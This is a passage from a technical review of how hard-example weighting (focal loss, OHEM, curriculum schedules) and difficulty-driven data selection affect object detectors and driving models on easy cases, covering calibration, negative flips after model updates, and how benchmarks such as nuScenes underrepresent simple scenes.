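With γ = 0, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the weight of easy examples more sharply, and γ = 2 worked best in the paper's tests.

| p, the probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy | Weight (1 − p)² | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
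|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.09 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An example with p = 0.1 has about 22 times the loss of one with p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 1,770 times under focal loss. In the image with 100,000 background regions, focal loss reduces the total background loss from 1,005 to 0.1, so the 10 object regions account for 99% of the loss.

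On COCO, focal loss raised AP from 31.1% with the best fixed weight to 34.0%. Raising γ to 5 increased the emphasis on hard examples but lowered AP to 32.2%, so that emphasis can be too strong. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best version of OHEM. OHEM discards easy regions, whereas focal loss keeps them at a low weight. The result suggests that easy regions still help training, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

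To see which examples lose weight, Lin and colleagues took a trained detector and calculated the focal loss for about 10 million background regions and 100,000 object regions, using several values of γ. Among object regions, the hardest 20% accounted for roughly half of the loss, and raising γ changed this only slightly. Among background regions, γ = 2 concentrated the vast majority of the loss in a small fraction of regions. Focal loss therefore mainly stops easy background from dominating, and does little to shift weight from easy objects to hard ones.

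Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2023) write in *Curricular Object Manipulation in LiDAR-based Object Detection* that modern detectors usually include some form of hard example mining, through OHEM, focal loss or a variant of it. Yet detectors usually score highest on easy cases. If such losses reliably reversed that pattern, we would expect to see the reversal in most published results.

### Why a low weight need not cause forgetting

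In focal loss, an example's weight rises if the detector gets worse at it. If p for a clearly visible car falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the car's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25. Shrivastava and colleagues argue similarly that if training with OHEM neglected a class, the loss on that class would grow until its regions were among the 64 selected.

The loss itself understates how quickly this correction grows. Parameters move in proportion to the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes with the detector's raw output. The formulas in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* give these sizes:

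| p | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, focal loss with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.102 |

When the probability the detector assigns to the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the gradient triples under cross-entropy but grows about 25-fold under focal loss, so an easy example that the detector starts to get wrong soon regains its influence on training.

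This protects the detector against forgetting easy cases but does not guarantee high confidence on them. Close to p = 1, the focal gradient is roughly 3(1 − p)³, so training does almost nothing to raise an easy example from 0.9 to 0.99. Small conflicting updates from harder examples may be enough to keep it at 0.9. The protection also works only for cases that appear in the training data. If few simple scenes are collected, no loss function can reveal that the detector has become worse at them.

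### When easy examples can still lose out

Suppose a detector encounters 100 similar image regions. Ninety show a pedestrian in plain view, and ten show a life-size person on an advertisement, which counts as background. If the network is too small to tell the two kinds apart, it has to give all 100 the same pedestrian score.

With cross-entropy, the best score is 0.9, the true share of pedestrians. With focal loss and γ = 2, it is about 0.69, because the ten advertisements have higher losses and keep more of their weight. If OHEM selects the 20 regions with the highest loss, the score settles near 0.5. When the score is above 0.5, OHEM selects all ten advertisements and only ten pedestrians, which pushes the score down. When it is below 0.5, OHEM selects only pedestrians, which pushes it up.

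The detector gives the ninety clear pedestrians lower confidence scores because of ten confusing images. A larger network could learn to recognise advertisements, which would remove the conflict. Zhou and Wu (2021) make a more general version of this argument in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*. They assume that hard examples call for a more complex model than easy ones, and infer that giving hard examples more weight raises the best model complexity for the whole task. A detector that has to run quickly on a car's computer may not have that extra capacity. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on detectors of different sizes.

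**Wrong labels** cause a similar conflict that a larger network can't properly resolve. Suppose the ten regions are real pedestrians whom the labellers missed. The detector's correct answers then count as errors in training. If the detector gives one of these regions a pedestrian score of 0.9, it gives background, the labelled class, a probability of 0.1. Under focal loss, that one missing label contributes as much loss as 1,770 correctly labelled pedestrians with the same score. Its gradient is about 380 times as large as that of one correctly labelled pedestrian, compared with 9 times under cross-entropy.

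Zhou and Wu tested the effect of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they mislabelled 40% of the training images, accuracy was 84.6% with a weighting function that favoured easy examples and 75.5% with the same function set to favour hard ones. With 20% mislabelled, the figures were 89.3% and 82.3%.

Focal loss can outperform cross-entropy even when labels are wrong. In the test with 40% wrong labels, focal loss scored 80.5% and cross-entropy 70.8%. In another test, with 60% of labels replaced at random, focal loss did slightly worse, at 51.9% against 53.1%. Both tests had a much higher share of wrong labels than a carefully checked driving dataset should have, so we can't use them to estimate the harm to a driving detector.

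**Understated confidence** can arise even with correct labels and a large network, because some images really are ambiguous. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the score that minimises focal loss generally differs from the true probability. When there are only two classes, the score of the likelier class is always too low unless the answer is certain or the classes are equally likely. Their formula for converting focal scores into true probabilities gives these values for γ = 2:

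| True frequency of the object | Score that minimises cross-entropy | Score that minimises focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Lin and colleagues combined γ = 2 with fixed weights of 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background. With these settings, the best score for a true frequency of 0.9 falls further, to about 0.60.

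With only two classes, this effect doesn't change AP, because focal loss compresses the scores but keeps their order, and AP depends only on the order. But a vehicle has to use a score threshold to decide which detections to act on. If a developer sets it at 0.7, believing the scores are probabilities, a detector trained with focal loss and no fixed weight will drop objects whose true probability is below about 0.91. The developer could avoid this by choosing the threshold from the detector's measured precision and recall, or by applying the conversion formula. The risk is greater when a team replaces one detector with another and keeps the old threshold, or when later software combines scores from several sensors as if they were probabilities.

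The effect is also unlikely to cause an inverted profile. In theory, focal loss leaves the score at 1 when the label is certain, and an unobstructed pedestrian in daylight is close to certain. Less certain cases lose more of their score. In practice, neural networks also tend to be overconfident, which can cancel out this lowering of scores. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the largest network gave the most reliable confidence with γ = 2, and the smallest did so with plain cross-entropy. Across 30 further datasets, cross-entropy was usually the better choice.

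### Which candidate boxes matter most

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same object. It keeps the one with the highest score and removes those that overlap it heavily, so an accurate box needs to outscore its neighbours. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *Prime Sample Attention in Object Detection* that training should emphasise the best-placed box around each object, which they call a prime sample. Prime samples tend to have a low loss. Hard boxes tend to be badly placed, for example covering only half a car, and raising their scores can lead the detector to discard a better box.

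They trained Faster R-CNN, a successor to Fast R-CNN, on COCO with different emphases. "Random" means that training used a random selection of boxes.

| Object boxes | Background boxes | AP (%) | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 36.4 | 21.6 | 40.1 | 46.6 |
| Hard | Random | 36.0 | 21.1 | 39.5 | 45.8 |
| Prime | Random | 38.0 | 22.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
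| Random | Hard | 36.9 | 21.2 | 40.7 | 48.5 |
| Hard | Hard | 36.8 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 48.5 |
| Prime | Prime | 38.5 | 22.2 | 41.5 | 50.8 |

Emphasising hard object boxes lowered AP for objects of every size, with the largest drop, 0.8 points, for large objects. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that hard example mining harms easy objects. Emphasising hard background boxes instead raised AP for large objects by 1.9 points and slightly lowered it for small ones. These results suggest that OHEM's benefits come from the background boxes, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' findings on focal loss.

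The drop is small, and Cao and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. Emphasis explains only part of the gain from prime samples, because the method also adds a term that links each box's class score to the accuracy of its position. Without that term, emphasising prime object boxes gave an AP of 37.1%. An easy box can also belong to a difficult object, so these results are limited evidence about simple scenes.

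### Easy-first and hard-first weighting

Zhou and Wu argue that the right emphasis depends on the training data. Let d be an example's difficulty. The ideal weight is

w(d) = (share of examples with difficulty d in the ideal mix) / (their share in the training data)

If the ideal mix is half easy and half hard but the training data is 90% easy, easy examples should have a weight of 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and hard ones a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1). If the training data is 90% hard, the weights swap. Nobody knows the ideal mix for a real task, so the formula illustrates the principle but doesn't give usable weights.

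To test it, they trained the YOLOv4 detector on four versions of PASCAL VOC. One was the full set of 16,551 images, which they treated as having an excess of easy examples. The others had 8,000 images each. For the mostly hard set, they chose the 7,000 images with the highest loss and added 1,000 at random from the rest. They tested every detector on the same 4,952 images. Focal loss favours hard examples when γ is positive, so they used a negative γ to favour easy ones. They also tested their own weighting function, FlexW.

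| Training images | Focal loss, hard-first | Focal loss, easy-first | FlexW, hard-first | FlexW, easy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, mostly easy | 75.2% | 67.0% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| Mostly hard | 66.6% | 68.3% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Medium difficulty | 55.7% | 62.4% | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Half easiest, half hardest | 61.8% | 57.7% | 61.4% | 59.5% |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the full set has twice as many images as the others. Hard-first weighting beat the alternative by 8.2 points with focal loss on the full set, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the mostly hard set.

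Developers of driving systems often collect difficult scenes deliberately, so a loss that favours hard examples emphasises difficulty a second time. The experiment suggests that this can lower overall performance, which supports the weaker hypothesis that easy cases get too little training. But Zhou and Wu report only mean AP over the whole test set, so the lost accuracy may have been on easy images, hard ones or both. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs in this experiment, so the 1.7-point difference is less certain than the 8.2-point one.

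### Easy-to-hard training on lidar data

Curriculum training changes the emphasis over time, starting with easy examples and moving on to harder ones. Zhu and colleagues applied it to three lidar detectors on Waymo's data. Their method, COM, has two parts. One changes the weight of each object in the loss:

w = 1 + h × (1 − e^(−5s)) / (1 + e^(−5s))

Here s is the detector's score for the object minus a running average of scores, so easy objects have a positive s. The value of h shrinks during training. If it starts at 1, an object scoring 0.4 above average has a weight of 1.76 at first, and one 0.4 below average has a weight of 0.24. The weights are 1.38 and 0.62 halfway through training, and both are 1 at the end.

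The other part of COM changes data augmentation. Lidar training commonly copies objects from other scans into the current one to give the detector more examples. COM copies mostly easy objects at first and harder ones later. It estimates difficulty for groups of objects with similar distance, size, viewing angle and visible surface. When Zhu and colleagues tried each property alone, distance helped most.

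The table shows the effect of the loss alone, compared with the same detectors trained with random copying and no curriculum. LEVEL_2 includes the objects in LEVEL_1 and adds harder ones.

| Detector and class | LEVEL_1 AP (%) | LEVEL_2 AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND, vehicles | 72.40 → 72.82 | 63.95 → 64.35 |
| PointPillars, vehicles | 70.00 → 70.78 | 61.70 → 62.43 |
| CenterPoint, vehicles | 71.05 → 71.57 | 62.66 → 63.13 |
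| SECOND, pedestrians | 65.40 → 66.23 | 57.07 → 57.77 |
| PointPillars, pedestrians | 65.54 → 66.19 | 57.20 → 57.80 |
| CenterPoint, pedestrians | 73.62 → 74.16 | 65.84 → 66.36 |

Every score improved by 0.40 to 0.83 points. The gain was slightly larger at LEVEL_1 in all six comparisons, but never by more than 0.13 points, which is too little to show that easy objects benefited more. With both parts of COM, CenterPoint's AP on vehicles rose by 1.10 points at LEVEL_1 and 1.63 at LEVEL_2. If ordinary training had been sacrificing easy objects for hard ones, more emphasis on easy objects should have helped them most and perhaps made the hard ones worse, but both levels improved.

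The order mattered, however. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the loss weights so that hard objects came first, the detector performed worse than one trained without a curriculum. Reversing the order of the copied objects also gave worse results than standard training, in one case by 0.27 points.

The best results came when the extra weight on easy objects lasted until almost the end of training. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the detectors already used hard example mining. As the extra weight faded, the existing emphasis on hard objects took over.

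## What happens when training data is chosen for difficulty?

A loss function can only weight the examples in the training set. Developers of driving systems pick those examples from far more footage than anyone could label, and they mostly look for difficult cases, such as odd vehicles, hidden pedestrians and scenes the current model got wrong. Simple scenes may therefore make up a smaller share of the training set than of the original footage.

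### From fleet recordings to training data

Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) explains how one robotaxi company chooses its data. Its main example is a pedestrian who may step out from between two parked cars:

1. The company's cars record their drives. A query searches the logs for moments when the perception system had trouble with a largely hidden pedestrian, or when the software predicted the pedestrian's movement badly.
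2. Human annotators label the scenes with poor detections. Where the prediction was at fault, a high-quality perception system running offline can produce the labels.
3. Once there are enough new examples, engineers retrain the models on the expanded data.
4. They test the new models on a dedicated set of pedestrian scenes and on the overall dataset. If results improve on both, the models can go back to the cars, which carry on recording.

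Writing such queries by hand is slow, so newer tools search by example. Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes Motional's Omnitag, which converts video, sound and lidar scans into lists of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies a few examples and refines them with the software's suggestions. A small model then learns from these examples and tags the rest of the archive.

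Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, automates more of the process. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a Mobileye paper, reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data each day. A program called Meteor examines the current model's failures and proposes a cause, for example that the model misses people whose legs or head are hidden. It then retrieves more such scenes and accepts the explanation only if the model does significantly worse on them than on average. Those scenes go into training, along with artificial variations from a second program, Genario.

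Researchers have similar methods. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025), for instance, presents a method that finds unusual objects with outlier detection and selects scenes containing them for labelling. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, summarise many such criteria in one score for a scene s:

V(s) = w₁ × risk + w₂ × the model's uncertainty + w₃ × distance from the existing training data

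The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term. An empty road at noon scores low on all three terms. Xu and colleagues also recommend careful manual labels for high-value scenes and cheaper, automated labels for common ones, so simple scenes could end up with fewer and worse labels.

### The case for neglecting ordinary scenes

Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. That figure describes new recordings, not the share of difficult scenes in the training set. A new recording may add little if the company already has many similar examples. Motional argues that more sedans would improve detection of standard cars only marginally, whereas one futuristic racing trike might help a great deal.

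Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, make Mobileye's case using the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. If this happens in a fraction p of the data, even a model that fails every time adds only about p to the average loss, so ordinary training does little to correct the failure. Collecting more data of every kind reduces the loss slowly. They cite a rule of thumb that loss is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples and α is typically below 0.1. With α = 0.1, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

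They propose a different training objective:

minimise over θ the maximum over s of E[ℓ(θ) | s]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s is a type of scenario and E[ℓ(θ) | s] is the average loss within that type. Training reduces the loss on whichever type the model currently handles worst. Taken literally, this objective gives simple scenes no influence until their loss is the highest. Suppose the loss is 0.6 on fallen motorcyclists and 0.02 on clearly visible pedestrians. An update that cuts the first to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.05 counts as an improvement, with no penalty for the higher loss on pedestrians. Any real system would also train on ordinary data, which limits the damage, so the amount of ordinary data matters.

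### How many simple scenes are enough?

Adding hard scenes lowers the share of simple ones without lowering their number. Suppose a training set has 90,000 simple scenes and 10,000 hard ones, and a developer adds 50,000 more hard scenes. The simple share falls from 90% to 60%. If the length of training stays fixed at 1.5 million examples, however, the detector trains on each simple scene 10 times instead of 15. If storage or labelling costs cap the set at 100,000 scenes, the developer has to drop 50,000 simple ones, leaving 40,000.

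Because simple scenes are so abundant, even removing many of them may do little harm. If the rule of thumb with α = 0.1 applied to simple scenes alone, halving their number would multiply the loss by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and cutting it to a tenth would multiply the loss by 1.26. If misses rose in proportion, a detector that missed 1% of clearly visible pedestrians would miss 1.07% after the first cut and 1.26% after the second. By the same arithmetic, adding more simple scenes achieves little. The rule describes average loss over whole datasets, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

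Selection can also correct itself, much as focal loss does. If the model misses a clearly visible pedestrian, a loop that searches for failures will select that example, provided it can detect the failure. New recordings have no labels to check against. If the detector confidently reports an empty road, a search for uncertain predictions won't find the mistake, and neither will a query for night scenes or hidden pedestrians. A stronger offline model might catch it, as might tracking software if the pedestrian is detected in one frame but not the next.

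Developers may also assume that easy cases need no attention. In an account of its search tools, Motional says its vehicles are already very capable of routine driving, such as letting a clearly visible pedestrian cross, and it reserves targeted training for unusual or complicated encounters. The company may be right about routine driving, but it gives no error rates to support its assessment.

### Placing objects where the detector does worst

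In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) compared training on deliberately difficult examples with training on random ones. They used nuScenes, which has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes, and built a 3D model of each street from its recordings. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly turn back into camera images.

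They then inserted objects, such as cars, buses, bicycles and traffic cones, from a library of about ten models per class. They added no pedestrians. The software chose a random point on the road, rejected it if the new object would collide with another or be largely invisible, and rendered the edited image. Because the software had placed the object, it had the object's exact 3D box.

For the hard version, the software tried 16 random placements, ran the detector on each edited image and kept the image with the highest loss. Zanjani and colleagues tested two detectors: FCOS3D, which uses one camera image at a time, and SparseBEV, which combines all six cameras. They trained each detector on edited images alone and, separately, on a mix of real and edited images. All tests used real images.

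| Detector | Training images | Random placement, mAP (%) | Highest-loss placement, mAP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Edited only | 31.48 | 30.61 | −0.87 |
| FCOS3D | Real and edited | 33.20 | 33.51 | +0.31 |
| SparseBEV | Edited only | 34.97 | 34.57 | −0.40 |
| SparseBEV | Real and edited | 37.17 | 36.73 | −0.44 |

Random placement scored higher in three of the four comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.35 points. Each figure is a single score, with no range from repeated training runs. As a rough guide to chance variation, Ulurak and Kıraç's ten runs of MonoMIP on KITTI had a standard deviation of 0.30 points. If these detectors vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. Three of the four gaps are about that size or smaller, and the largest is about twice that. If neither method were better, random placement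 would still score higher in at least three of four independent comparisons about 31% of the time.

In the mixed setting, training with either the hardest or random placements beat training only on real images, which scored 32.57% for FCOS3D and 35.77% for SparseBEV. Choosing the hardest of 16 placements took extra computation and brought no consistent benefit over choosing one at random.

In a related test, Zanjani and colleagues varied occlusion instead of loss. They placed objects so that they overlapped others in the image as little or as much as possible, then trained SparseBEV on real and edited images together. Its mAP was 36.51% with low occlusion and 36.41% with high occlusion. Scores for individual classes changed much more, with motorcycles gaining 1.7 points from high occlusion and barriers losing 1.9. Training with high occlusion also made the detector's estimates of objects'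 headings more accurate, so difficult examples may help one part of the task with little effect on the overall score.

Zanjani and colleagues suspect that random placement does well because it supplies both easy and hard examples, while the hardest ones are too difficult for the detector to learn much from. Variety may matter too. With only one object model per class and one inserted object per camera view, SparseBEV still reached 36.94%, so varied positions seem to matter more than varied appearance. Always choosing the worst placement could reduce that variety. It could also favour badly rendered images, since a badly drawn car would produce a high loss.

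The experiment's main limitation for judging easy cases is that the published scores don't separate near, visible objects from distant or hidden ones, so the lost fraction of a point could have come from either group. The experiment gives weak evidence that seeking out high-loss examples wastes effort, and no direct evidence that doing so makes detectors worse at easy cases.

### Rare vehicles and badly visible ones

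Some examples are difficult because the detector has seen too few like them, and others because the sensors recorded too little. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, argue that only the first kind justifies the cost of new labels. An oddly shaped truck in plain view becomes easier to detect with more training examples, but a car with three lidar points on it stays ambiguous however many similar cars the detector has seen.

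Their team at Waymo trained a lidar detector on a fully labelled 10% of the Waymo dataset's training set and treated the rest as unlabelled. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks for human labelling, about 3% of those remaining. A track is one object followed through a recording. The detector's own output supplied labels for everything else. Two of the methods looked for rare objects:

- **Density** takes the detector's internal description x of each object and estimates p(x), how common such descriptions are. The rareness score is −log p(x), so unusual objects score highest.
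- **Filtered disagreement** runs five detectors that differ only in their random starting point and measures how much their confidence in an object varies. It then discards objects 50 metres or more away and those with 200 lidar points or fewer.

The table gives AP with a required overlap of 0.5. "Regular" vehicles are 3 to 7 metres long and make up 96% of the total, while "large" ones are longer than that.

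| How the method chose tracks to label | Regular vehicles, AP (%) | Large vehicles, AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 86.4 | 35.0 |
| At random | 88.1 | 35.5 |
| Wrong or unconfident detections | 87.5 | 34.1 |
| Disagreement, unfiltered | 87.9 | 35.3 |
| Filtered disagreement | 89.3 | 47.8 |
| Density | 88.8 | 48.3 |

Training on examples the detector got wrong gave slightly worse results than training on randomly chosen ones, for both regular and large vehicles, even though this method used the true labels to find the errors. It still raised the score on regular vehicles by 1.1 points compared with adding no new labels.

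The two versions of the disagreement method make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether they filter out distant and sparsely scanned objects. Adding the filter raised AP by 1.4 points on regular vehicles and by 12.5 on large ones. The detector learned more when the labelling budget was spent on objects that were easy to see but that the models disagreed about. The filter also raised the share of large vehicles among the chosen tracks from 14% to 25%, which helps explain the larger gain on those vehicles.

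This is stronger evidence than the object-placement experiment that concentrating on hard cases has a downside. Error-based selection slightly reduced performance on common vehicles. But "regular" refers to length, and the group includes many cars that are distant or half hidden, so the results don't show whether performance also fell on easily visible ones.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a stronger automatic labeller, which bears on the worry about cheap labels for common scenes. With human labels for only the original 10% of the data, the detector reached 91.0% on regular vehicles, compared with 90.0% when people had labelled everything. On large vehicles it reached only 41.9%, compared with 60.2%. Adding rare tracks chosen by density and then filtered for visibility raised the result for large vehicles to 57.1%, while regular vehicles stayed almost unchanged at 90.9%. In this case,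 developers could spend their labelling budget on rare objects with almost no loss on common ones, because the common ones kept their automatic labels.

### Adding simulated rain, darkness and turns

*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating easy conditions from hard ones, though it measures planning instead of detection. The system, a language model adapted to take in camera images, predicts where the car should go over the next few seconds. The error is the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the human driver's actual path.

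In one study, the training data combined 28,130 real samples from nuScenes with one of two sets of simulated samples. The first set followed the mix of scenes in nuScenes, which is mostly daytime driving on dry, straight roads. The second had many more night scenes, rain, turns and dangerous events, such as pedestrians stepping into the road. The tests used real nuScenes data.

| Test condition | Real data only (m) | Plus ordinary mix (m) | Plus hard-case mix (m) |
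|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Straight road | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Sunny | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Night | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Turn | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| Rain | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The hard-case data improved performance in every condition, including the easy ones. However, the ordinary mix helped more on straight roads, by 5 centimetres, and in sunshine, by 4 centimetres, as the weaker hypothesis about training predicts. These differences were small compared with the gain of 57 centimetres on turns, and a developer who saw only these figures would surely choose the hard-case mix.

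The system did not perform better in hard conditions than in easy ones, though the gap between sunshine and rain disappeared at the reported precision. The conditions overlap, since a sunny scene may include a turn, so their results are not independent.

Performance in easy conditions didn't suffer partly because the "hard-case" set contained many easy samples. Of its 47,553 samples, 27,891 were in daylight, more than the 24,745 daylight samples in the real data. Adding the set cut the daytime share of the training data from 88% to 70% but more than doubled the number of daytime samples.

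The benefit also depends on the model. VAD, an earlier driving system that Xiao and colleagues trained on the same hard-case mix, improved by about 4% in daylight and sunshine but only about 1% at night and in rain. VAD may have been unable to carry much over between simulated and real images, which differ. Selecting difficult training data does not guarantee that the improvement will come on difficult cases.

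### Throwing ordinary data away

A direct test of data pruning would discard simple scenes in steps, keep the hard ones and score the detector separately on easy and hard objects. Zhou and Wu made a similar change to the mix by training a detector on mostly hard photographs, but they reported only one overall score.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) pruned the training data for a system that learns to drive in the CARLA simulator by imitating an expert program. Much of the data was repetitive, with many frames of a car waiting at a red light, for example. They kept every frame in which the expert's target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second or its path turned by more than 0.5 degrees. These frames made up about 40% of the data. They also kept a random 14% of the rest, and doubled the number of passes through the pruned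 data to keep the total amount of training about the same.

When about half the frames were removed, the driving score on a hidden set of routes rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6 out of 100. Scores this low are a poor basis for judging routine driving, but the result supports the view that much ordinary data is redundant. The removal method was also sensible because it kept frames that added information, whether or not they were easy, and a random sample of the rest.

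A cruder rule in the original training method, which gave frequent speed classes less weight in the loss, hurt performance. Frequency was a poor guide to importance, because the most common class, a target speed of zero, included some of the most critical frames, such as stops for pedestrians, as well as dull ones, such as long waits at red lights. When Zimmerlin and colleagues removed the weights, the driving score on a set of short routes, averaged over three training runs, rose from 82 to 85.

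### Old successes lost in an update

Each turn of the data loop ends with a new model replacing an old one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied what such replacements break. A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Over N test cases, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

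A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative one. Accuracy can therefore rise while many old successes disappear. Suppose a company adds hard scenes to its training data and compares the old and new detectors on 1,000 pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Number | Old detector finds | Newly found | Newly missed | New detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
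| Easy | 800 | 784 (98%) | 8 | 16 | 776 (97%) |
| Hard | 200 | 116 (58%) | 42 | 14 | 144 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 50 | 30 | 920 (92%) |

Overall recall rises by 2 points, and the negative flip rate is 3%. The new detector misses 50% more easy pedestrians (24 instead of 16), but its profile still looks normal. Evaluating a detector also requires counting new false alarms, which this table leaves out.

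Retraining can cause such flips even when the data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images only one of them was right, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of 3%. To show that hard scenes caused the extra misses in the table, the company would need to retrain on the old data as well, preferably several times, and count the easy pedestrians that each of those detectors newly missed.

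Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, adds a term to the training loss that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's output. The penalty has a weight of α on every training example, plus β on those the old model got right. Despite the similar name, focal distillation does roughly the opposite of focal loss, because it emphasises examples that a model already handles well. The table shows updates between models of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

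| Training method | New model's error (%) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Extra weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34 | 5.72 |
| Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Several models combined, old and new | 25.98 | 1.70 |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips but raised error by 0.18 points. Combining several models worked even better but needed about 16 times as many parameters, which would be hard to fit in a car. Giving more weight to examples the old model got right, the obvious way to protect easy cases, did little. On iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, it raised the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%, while focal distillation lowered it to 2.71%. The old model's output seems to contain useful information that the labels lack.

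*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the same pattern when the training data grows. Retraining a classifier on the larger dataset improves it but produces many negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews other remedies. One caps the flip rate during training. Another keeps the old model running alongside the new one and chooses between their predictions case by case, which in a vehicle would mean running two detectors.

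Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, examine how the choice of new examples affects flips. In active learning, a model's current state determines which examples people label next, as in the fleet loop. They trained image classifiers in rounds, adding examples the model was uncertain about. Accuracy rose steadily, but the negative flip rate fell on a 10-class task and rose on a 100-class task. It also rose when they made the classes unequal in size, as classes are in road data.

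They then ran an idealised experiment in which they knew all the labels and drew new examples at random from one group at a time:

- Examples that the previous and current models both got right produced the fewest flips but also the smallest gain in accuracy.
- Examples that both models got wrong raised accuracy more but caused more flips.
- Examples that the previous model got right and the current one got wrong gave some of the highest accuracy, with fewer flips than those that both got wrong.

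Training on easy examples helps the model keep getting them right but teaches it little else. Examples it has recently stopped classifying correctly offer a better compromise. Because the labels are unknown, Benkert and colleagues look for unlabelled images on which the prediction has changed since the last round and estimate which of the new predictions are wrong. A fleet operator could similarly search for clearly visible pedestrians that the old detector reported and the new one does not. The experiments cover only image classification, where each image has a single answer, so how much a driving detector would benefit is uncertain.

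Existing checks could miss the problem. Motional's rule requires improvement on both the targeted scenes and the overall dataset, which is stricter than looking at one average. The detector in the worked example would still pass, because it finds more hard pedestrians and more pedestrians overall. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a record that links each version of a model to the data behind it. Engineers can use the record to trace a decline to the scenes they added or removed, but only after someone has noticed the decline.

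## Do benchmarks overlook simple scenes?

Developers would normally look for a decline on easy cases in the results of benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with standard scoring rules. But benchmarks can miss such a decline. Ordinary test sets consist mostly of simple scenes, so average scores are good and can hide a small loss. Test sets of selected difficult scenes leave out most simple ones, so they barely measure performance on easy cases.

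### How much of nuScenes is simple?

Much of the evidence comes from end-to-end driving models, which combine perception with planning the vehicle's path. Researchers often test these models on the nuScenes dataset. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73.9% of nuScenes data shows straight driving, a figure it credits to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). *CorrectAD* also used a private dataset, in which the most common behaviour was changing lanes, at 36%.

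Li, Yu and colleagues found that models tested on simple scenes rely mainly on the car's own speed and make little use of perception. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that receives the car's past path and speed but no camera images or lidar. It performed about as well on nuScenes as planners that use sensors, with an average position error about 20% lower. A model with poor perception could therefore get a good planning score. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that the error of the planner VAD rose by more than 800% when the researchers set its speed input to zero.

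Straight driving is easy to plan, but the scene may still be hard to see. For example, a car going straight at night can meet a half-hidden pedestrian. The 73.9% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of objects in nuScenes that are easy cases.

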